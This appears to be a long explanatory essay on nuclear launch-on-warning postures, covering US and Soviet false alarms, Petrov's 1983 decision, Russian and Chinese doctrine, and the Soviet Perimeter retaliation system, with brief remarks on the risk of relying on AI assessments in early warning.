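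The apparent attack came from exercise software that simulated a Soviet strike and had got into the live warning displays. The satellites had detected no launches, and neither had the radar sites NORAD checked with. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, officials dismissed the warning after six minutes. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm that week, which made people sceptical from the start.

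Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing the software on its computer when the simulated attack somehow moved to the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get the money.

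The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". He had some reason to worry, since an American alert could look like preparation for an attack. After the next false alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

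### Too many twos

The next false alarms came from a faulty electronic component. On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began looking for the fault.

At about 2.26 am on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. About 12 minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

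The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. As a result, the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off, even though NORAD had already judged the warning false. The alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the reserve centre's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six. The crews returned to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD quickly rejected the warning, and the duty officers' conference ended within about four minutes of the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

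The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's results to the other centres. NORAD constantly sent these centres a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route, so it stayed clear, and the staff could not see what they were sending.

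Staff could tell the warning was false because the satellites and coastal radars also sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, and that data showed no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and that the centres' displays showed different attacks. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so he didn't have to compare the two sets of data first. Afterwards, his orders were changed to require the comparison under most conditions. NORAD also changed the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting.

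The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Brzezinski recalled that his military aide, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the repeated twos in the missile counts. Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether the call happened at all.

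### How close it came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the people in the system had judged the data correctly, and starting bomber engines was a sensible precaution. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1985) later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the stronger case on the missiles, since nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president. But both alarms occurred in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been jumpier, and might have launched the bombers or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with serious tension or Soviet missile tests.

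In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but that the "human safeguards" had worked well. He also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, is less impressed by the human safeguards. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he pieced together the timeline from declassified documents and found that NORAD had repeatedly said there was no attack before the Pentagon's officer called in his superiors. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this is far too generous. In his view, neither conference on 3 June should have happened, and on 6 June SAC sounded its alarm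 again although everybody knew that the system was producing errors. The officers could see that their sensors showed no attack, but they had to follow checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

Podvig therefore doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a few random numbers. SAC could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have helped if nobody at NORAD knew how the system had reached its conclusion. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology, and he doesn't consider AI uniquely dangerous here.

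Comparing the two years supports his worry about AI. The June numbers were obvious nonsense and so easy to doubt, but the simulated attack in November was coherent and appeared on every screen. A faulty AI assessment could also be coherent, and officers would then depend on seeing the raw sensor data. Falcone and colleagues fear that new warning software could keep operators from seeing that data. They also point out that such a system would almost always correctly report "no attack", which could lead its operators to overestimate its reliability.

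### Odom's objections

Odom had criticized the launch option in a memo to Brzezinski a few weeks before the November alarm. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected to the choice of targets, because many of the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, along with some conventional military targets. The strike might still provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the American warheads in the second.

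He asked Brzezinski to have Brown remove the option, but Brzezinski probably didn't pass the memo on. The false alarms supported only part of his first objection. NORAD's computers produced convincing false warnings, but the satellites and radars correctly showed that no missiles were coming. His point about the targets is harder to answer, because there is little benefit in launching missiles before they are destroyed if they will only hit empty silos.

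### The case for keeping it

An enemy knows where the silos are and may destroy any missiles still in them. Supporters of launch on warning argue that an enemy has less reason to attack if he expects the missiles to be launched before his warheads arrive. This expectation can deter him even if he isn't certain. Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should be left unsure how it would respond.

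If an attacker's doubt about whether the United States would launch on warning is enough to deter an attack, the country can benefit from having the option without intending to use it. The 1975 RAND study recommended developing the capability for this reason, but also argued that saving the silo missiles was not important enough to justify depending on it. But a believable option requires missiles on alert, rehearsed crews and a procedure for asking the president within minutes whether to launch, all of which also operate during a false alarm.

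Another argument for silo missiles is that they would absorb an attack. An article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argued that an enemy would have to use many warheads on missile fields spread across five states, leaving fewer for the rest of the country. This may be a reason to have silos, but it isn't a reason to launch on warning, because the enemy has to use those warheads whether or not the missiles launch early.

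George W. Bush and Barack Obama both came to office critical of launch on warning. As a candidate in May 2000, Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". Burr notes that a law in force since 1996 stopped a president from taking the missiles off alert on his own. Obama called for reducing the role of launch on warning in nuclear planning. Neither changed the posture, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

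### Waiting for the explosion

The simplest alternative is to ride out the attack and then decide how to respond with the surviving forces. Absorbing an attack would be appalling, but launching early would not prevent it. If the alarm were false, that would become clear when no warheads arrived. Current policy already allows this approach, and Dumbacher says that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack.

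How much the United States would lose by waiting depends on how many of its weapons would survive a first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles probably survive. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos. If these findings are right, the original reason for launch on warning has largely gone, even without counting the submarines.

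Riding out an attack doesn't solve the problem of decapitation. To address it, James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a posture called "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order a retaliation that the forces would carry out only after a delay. He would cancel the order if no warheads arrived, but it would stand if he died or lost contact. He could also be selective, for instance by readying the missiles but keeping the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming anyone.

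Falcone and colleagues, who support the idea, say that it replaces a decision made under time pressure with one based on proof. It does give the president more time, but only by pre-delegating the launch for the length of the delay, perhaps an hour. Under launch on warning, nothing happens unless the president acts, whereas this arrangement is fail-deadly, because once he has given the order the attack goes ahead unless he cancels it. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly and then cut the president's communications. They reply that, with no real attack to destroy the links, there would be time and other ways to get the cancellation through. That seems likely for an accidental false alarm, but less likely for a deception by an enemy who had planned for those other ways.

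Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of problems with deterrence and reassuring allies. The delay also removes the main attraction of launch on warning, since the silo missiles would still be in the ground when the attack arrived. The proposal's advantage over riding out an attack is that the president's decision could take effect even if the president were killed. That advantage would matter less to a country that trusted its line of succession.

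### The posture in late 2026

The option to launch on warning appears to remain in place. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full review of nuclear policy. Elbridge Colby, who leads it, has said that it includes another look at the guidance for using nuclear weapons. The review focuses on giving the White House more options, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), but these would not give a president more time to decide.

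Colby's aim of putting less emphasis on "damage limitation", described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), could matter more. Damage limitation is the requirement to be able to attack an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the enemy's capacity to harm the United States. It is one of the main reasons for firing quickly, so putting less emphasis on it would weaken the case for launch on warning. But Colby has also confirmed that the country's declared policy on using nuclear weapons will stay the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

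The Air Force is keeping its missiles in silos, but it plans to replace Minuteman with a missile called Sentinel, whose estimated cost rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025, according to Fetter (2026) in *Forced Into the Right Decision*. It may buy land for 120 new silos, as Hadley reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). On 17 November 2026 it test-fired an unarmed Minuteman from California, shortly before a planned meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese leaders. The White House said the talks would touch on nuclear limits, according to Cook (2026) in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*. Gebara (2026) had told Congress in April that China too was moving towards launch on warning.

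## Warning and retaliation in the Soviet Union, Russia and China

The Soviet Union considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and decided not to rely on it. After an alarm, Soviet leaders would have readied their forces but waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. The evidence is fragmentary, and much of it comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Podvig (2025) compiles it in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* and concludes that not relying on launch on warning was perhaps the main reason Soviet false alarms were not more dangerous.

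### Why Soviet planners chose to wait

For most of the 1960s, Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would use their missiles. They seem to have assumed that a crisis would leave them time to ready the forces and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch. Later in the decade, a dispute known as the "small civil war" forced them to think harder, as rival design bureaus proposed different missiles to suit different strategies. A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country ride out an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. This strategy required hardened silos and favoured missiles with several warheads each.

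Soviet planners rejected launch on warning partly because they didn't need it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so many missiles would survive an attack and could still be launched if the order reached them.

Geography was the other reason. The United States had radars far forward, in places such as Greenland, but the Soviet Union had to put its radars on its own territory, where they would detect incoming missiles late. Satellites could raise the alarm sooner, but they added little or nothing to the decision time of leaders who waited for radar to confirm it.

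Soviet planners also wanted their missiles only to guarantee retaliation against a fairly small set of targets, a more modest aim than American damage limitation. Podvig cites one Soviet document in which about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. B in the threshold formula was therefore small.

### From alarm to launch order

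In peacetime, the Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If satellites or radars detected missiles, the early-warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Officers of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces may have had to confirm the alarm before it reached the General Staff, the military headquarters in Moscow. Some of the most serious alarms may have gone there automatically, with the officers' assessments sent later.

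Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer called the country's leaders over Kavkaz, a secure network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Their present-day Russian counterparts each have a portable terminal called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase". According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of the three. Podvig is less sure of the details but thinks a General Secretary almost certainly could not have acted alone.

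If the leaders agreed, they sent the preliminary command. This command made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything itself, so they could send it on evidence far too weak to justify a launch. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would give the launch order only after that confirmation, and they could still choose not to. Podvig thinks they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

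The preliminary command also guarded against decapitation. It authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if nuclear explosions had occurred and the post had established that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Perimeter was one way to send such an order to the silos. This pre-delegation was more limited than Eisenhower's, because the reserve post received its authority only when the leaders sent the preliminary command, while Eisenhower's commanders held theirs continuously for years.

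The procedure resembles Winnefeld's "decide under attack", but it was harder to trigger by deception, because an enemy who faked an attack and cut the leaders' communications would also have needed to set off real nuclear explosions.

The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though such a standard is hard to test. They were less strict about the leaders themselves. According to Podvig, nobody could skip the preliminary command, but the system technically allowed the leaders to order a launch on the warning alone. Waiting for an explosion was therefore a rule they were expected to follow, apparently with no lock to enforce it.

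### Launching while the attack continued

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack as well. Even a well-coordinated strike could not hit every target at once, so some missiles might still be launched after the first explosions. Engineers hardened the missiles and the command system so that a missile could take off after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. One large missile, the R-36M2, had a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. The programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s, according to Gennady Khromov, who worked for the Soviet commission overseeing the arms industry.

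Khromov wrote notes on this in his copy of a book Podvig had edited, and Podvig published them through his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). Khromov wrote that leaders could use the time before impact to decide on and prepare a response, but could give the order "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory. Riding out the attack remained the main option because it was easier to achieve and left more time to decide.

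He also corrected how writers use the Russian terms. *Otvetnyy udar* means retaliation after riding out an attack, and *vstrechnyy udar* means launch on warning. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* means launch under attack, but many writers have used it to mean launch on warning. This mistake makes the Soviet Union look more ready to launch on an alarm than it was.

Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, disagrees with this picture. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, he describes launch on warning as an option that both Russia and the United States still plan for, and adds that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever said it would rely mainly on retaliating after an attack. In his account, leaders would decide once radars had established the size of the attack and where the warheads were heading, which could be before any of them landed. Confusion over words can't explain that difference. But Khromov's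 rule is more specific, and Podvig recalls nothing in the Soviet documents he has seen that contradicts what Khromov told him. Dvorkin was writing mostly about the Russia of 2015, so he and Khromov may each be right about their own period.

The Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedure to the United States. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have helped, because Americans were already sceptical of the Soviet promise, made in 1982, not to use nuclear weapons first. But the silence gave anyone in Washington who assumed that Moscow would fire on warning one more reason to act quickly.

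### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, south-west of Moscow. The month had been tense since 1 September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. The satellite system, called Oko, had formally entered service only the previous December.

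A computer reported that a missile had taken off from the United States. It then reported four more and gave the report its highest reliability rating, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute.

The alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army. Podvig thinks it was then forwarded automatically to the General Staff, although historians differ on this. Oko's designers were proud that computers assessed the signals. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that leading specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion. An operator could still report through a separate channel and argue that his superiors should disregard the alarm.

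Petrov did exactly that. His crew had checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures did not confirm a launch. Chatham House attributes this to poor weather, in which case the lack of confirmation was weak evidence either way. Petrov gave more weight to other reasons for doubt. Despite the tension, he did not expect a surprise attack, and he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, launched from more than one base. He also knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because he didn't think such a rating was possible in those conditions.

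He later put the odds at 50/50. He reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, the ground radars showed nothing unusual a few minutes later, when any missiles should have come into view. A high-level commission found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting. The satellites had apparently picked up reflected sunlight.

Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and another officer might have trusted it more. Programmers could have coded his rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but his reasons for doubting the computer would have been much harder to code.

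### What Petrov prevented

In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes his decision slightly more cautiously, as one that "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". According to Chatham House, the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation.

Podvig set out his objections in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Above Petrov were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that officers at one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If they had all been fooled, he argues, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions that never came. Chatham House partly supports this view, because it names the preliminary command as the step that might have followed and accepts that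 Soviet policy was to launch under attack.

Podvig's argument about a launch is the stronger one. His certainty about the other officers is less well supported, and he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Even a preliminary command would have been serious, because it would have made the forces able to fire and given a reserve command post conditional authority over them, in one of the worst months of the Cold War. If American intelligence had noticed the change, analysts might have taken it as preparation for an attack.

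The Soviet procedure also limited the harm Petrov could do by wrongly dismissing an alarm. If the five missiles had been real, the radars would have detected them within minutes, and the country planned to absorb the first blows anyway. In a country that depends on launching on warning, an officer who dismisses a real alarm may cause it to lose the missiles in its silos. He would be under much more pressure than Petrov was to report a 50/50 alarm as genuine.

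### Training data, a stray order and a Norwegian rocket

Soviet officers were used to doubting their warning equipment. Satellites and radars misread natural phenomena, computers broke down, and false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. According to Podvig, this unreliability helped keep the country safe, because operators tended to suspect a fault first. A more reliable system would presumably weaken that habit.

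The Soviet Union had a similar accident nearly two years before an American exercise appeared on live warning screens. On 13 January 1978 a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show him the system at work, but did not tell his own superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system wrongly identified the trajectory of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

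Another error occurred in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the mistake and departed from the standard procedure. This is good evidence that people can stop an automatic error from spreading. It is less reassuring for planners who need every order to be obeyed, because a genuine alert might also arrive unexpectedly and look like a fault.

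In the best-known Russian episode, on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres within view of a Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. The early-warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

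President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to his military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No informed, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the 25th, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day. Even if Yeltsin was right, the procedure would have let him and his colleagues send only the preliminary command before an explosion, and there is no account of them sending it. Norway changed how it gives notice of launches, which was much cheaper than any change Russia could have made to its radars.

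### Russia's doctrine since 2020

Russia now says openly that it may launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this to data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles.

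The doctrine doesn't explicitly require the missiles or aircraft to be carrying nuclear weapons. It seems to require that the attack threaten Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, but Podvig thinks the drafters left this vague on purpose. The old Soviet trigger condition was much narrower. A radar track, unlike an explosion, doesn't show whether a warhead is nuclear.

Podvig doesn't know how far the published policy has changed the actual procedure. The policy may be meant mainly to make an attacker less certain of what Russia would do. Russia's geography hasn't changed, so its leaders would still have very little time to decide, and he sees no strong reason for them to have abandoned the Soviet approach. He adds that false alarms would become more dangerous if they did adopt launch on warning.

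Outsiders can't easily tell how good Russia's "reliable data" would be. Dvorkin reports that the last of the old warning satellites stopped working in 2014. In December 2025 Podvig wrote that only one of their replacements might still be working (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2025). He softened this claim two weeks later, after colleagues pointed out that four satellites had shifted their orbits together, as they would in a planned manoeuvre (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2026). The status of some radars was also uncertain when he updated his map of the network in August 2026 (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2026).

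He does not find a loss of satellites alarming in itself, because Russia depends on them less than the United States does. But this is reassuring only if Russia still waits for explosions before retaliating. Without working satellites, a Russian president who launched on warning would have to act on radar data alone, in the few minutes after the radars detected the missiles.

In 2015 Dvorkin proposed that the Russian and American presidents jointly give up launch on warning and stop rehearsing it. Neither side could have verified the promise at first, but he compared it to their existing promise not to aim missiles at each other, which can't be verified either. He argued that both countries would keep their deterrent because enough of their forces would survive an attack. Since then, Russia's written policy, at least, has moved toward launch on warning.

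### China's early warning counterstrike

China started from a much slower posture. Its strategists traditionally held that a country able to retaliate after an attack did not need early warning. It kept most of its warheads in central storage at Baoji, sometimes hundreds of miles from the missiles. In a crisis, troops would have had to truck the warheads to the bases, as the military blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024) points out. This made a launch on a false alarm practically impossible, but an enemy could have exploited the delay.

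Chinese military writers have discussed a faster response for over a decade. In a 2013 textbook, the army's Academy of Military Science described launching a counterattack after "truly ascertaining" that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded. The Chinese term for this translates as "early warning counterstrike", and the Pentagon treats it as similar to launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is probably adopting this approach.

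In its December 2025 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert in time for China to launch its own missiles before impact. The Pentagon also believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos in its three new missile fields, which can hold up to 320.

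After an alert in the fourth minute of a half-hour flight, confirmation and launch use up much of the remaining time, as they do in the United States. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng cites, expects the posture to leave only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

The claim about the silos is uncertain. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in satellite images to corroborate it, although the Pentagon may have other intelligence. Even loaded silos would not prove that China plans to launch on warning. The missiles may have no warheads, and a Swedish research institute estimated in 2024 that China had mounted only about 24 warheads on missiles. Ready missiles can also be used to retaliate quickly after an attack. China fired several intercontinental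 missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which is consistent with preparing either to launch on warning or to retaliate after an attack.

China's own statements are ambiguous. In a policy paper of November 2025, the government repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first and said it was improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Chinese authorities also disagree about whether launching on warning would break the promise. According to the 2013 textbook, it would not, presumably because the enemy would have fired first. Fu Cong, formerly the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that it would, and called on all nuclear states to give up the practice. If China launched on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first,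 whatever its leaders believed.

Much therefore depends on how China would check a warning. Korda thinks China is building a system that, like the American one, uses both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China will insist on separate confirmation. Chinese engineers are working on software that merges data from many sensors into a single assessment, which is faster and more reliable if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only that assessment can't tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile, or whether a strong false signal from one outweighed the data from the other. Merging the data can also hide a fault that the sensors share.

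Richter and Tom's evidence comes mostly from technical journals, which are a better guide to what interests Chinese engineers than to what commanders would require. They acknowledge that outsiders can't be very confident. They also found Chinese experts who worry about false alarms. In 2021, one of these experts cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the army's newspaper as a warning against automating retaliation.

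Richter and Tom consider automated retaliation unlikely in China, and Cheng doubts that Xi Jinping would delegate the decision to his officers. Xi has concentrated power in his own hands and repeatedly purged the leaders of the missile force. Without automation or delegation, China would face the same problem as the United States, where one man has to decide within minutes.

China could avoid it by using early warning as the Soviet Union did, to ready its forces while waiting for an explosion. The 2020 edition of the military textbook allows for this. It calls for high alert and a rapid launch once the order arrives, but no longer includes the passage about launching before the enemy's warheads explode.

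## The Soviet Perimeter system

A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating needs someone who can still give the order afterwards. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had destroyed Moscow and cut the normal lines of communication. It had sensors, a protected bunker and rockets that carried radio transmitters. The better evidence suggests that someone in the bunker still had to act for the system to retaliate, although the Soviet officials who should know best contradict one another. Western writers often call Perimeter the Dead Hand and describe it instead as a machine that would have retaliated by itself.

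### Fear for Moscow

Soviet officers had reason to doubt that their orders would get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out attack the country could launch 2 per cent of its missiles, largely because orders would not reach the survivors. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent.

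An enemy who knew this would aim at the leaders and their communications first. According to a book review quoted in Slate, Soviet leaders feared that missiles from American submarines could destroy Moscow in 13 minutes. In December 1983, the United States stationed very accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar detection and the impact.

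*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officials, conducted for the Pentagon. One of them, Vitalii Kataev, had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms. He pointed out that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so the only target he could see for them was the leadership in Moscow. He also thought the Americans would have to fire the Pershings early in a war, before Warsaw Pact troops overran them. His department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night.

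General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that radar would confirm an intercontinental attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Planners expected to have about the same time against a Pershing. But satellites would have reported the intercontinental missiles about 16 minutes before radar did, leaving time to wake the leaders and get them on the line. A Pershing fired from Germany had too short a flight to allow that.

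Perimeter can't have begun because of the Pershings, though they may have made it more urgent. Blair dates the scheme to the 1970s, and Kataev said that design work on the command rockets started in the mid-1960s. The submarines and the poor communications are more likely reasons. Both worried the Soviets because they believed the Americans might attack. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that almost every Soviet interviewee thought the United States was preparing a first strike.

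### From the bunker to the silos

Perimeter was normally switched off. In a crisis, according to Blair, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the missile unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise kept to itself so that nobody lower down could fire the missiles. After that, the station's crew and equipment could operate without further input from Moscow. In Podvig's account, the leaders' preliminary command gave them this authority.

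Thompson describes what followed as a chain of if-then steps. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build the system.

If someone switched Perimeter on, a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the readings indicated one, the system would check whether any link to the General Staff's war room still worked. If one did, and no further signs of attack appeared for a set period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would shut down. The designers reasoned that someone who could order a counterattack was then still alive. If no link worked, launch authority would pass immediately to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who might be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. That person would then decide whether to launch.

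Perimeter was therefore fail-safe while it was in contact with Moscow and fail-deadly once it lost contact. Losing contact alone would have had no effect, so its trigger condition was much stricter than the one the American major at Kunsan thought he was working under.

According to Blair, the station would have sent the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets at sites as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would record the order and launch themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and broadcast the order directly to the missiles, including those on trucks. The missiles would then fire without help from local crews. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the figure he gave for the silos of ordinary missiles.

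The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test.

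The exercise showed that the relay worked. It is weaker evidence that the sensors worked, because Blair doesn't explain what made the station's instruments register a nuclear attack. Presumably somebody simulated the readings.

### How automatic it was

Perimeter could have automated two separate steps, deciding to send the launch order and transmitting it to the missiles. Accounts broadly agree that the transmission was automatic. Podvig, in replies to readers of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, complained that writers confuse this with an automatic decision. Even if missiles launch without their local crews, a person in a bunker can still have given the order.

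Blair's 1993 article makes that person's role sound small. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible. In a 2003 article quoted in Slate, Blair called the retaliation "semi-automatic" and described a single person inside a mountain who would receive the authority to launch.

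Yarynich described a crew with more freedom than Blair did. He told Thompson that designers had proposed several systems before 1985 that needed no human, and that the high command had rejected them all. He said that the people in the bunker could launch if there were explosions and all communications had failed, and he stressed the word "can". His account and Blair's may describe the same arrangement, because turning a key is a mechanical procedure but also a decision if the officer is allowed not to turn it.

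Firmer evidence comes from a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that an important proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, after notifying the enemy. Belyakov wanted such a system and was writing for colleagues, so he had no obvious reason to pretend that it didn't exist. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the idea never won enough support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in this way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he says that outsiders don't know how much freedom the reserve command post had.

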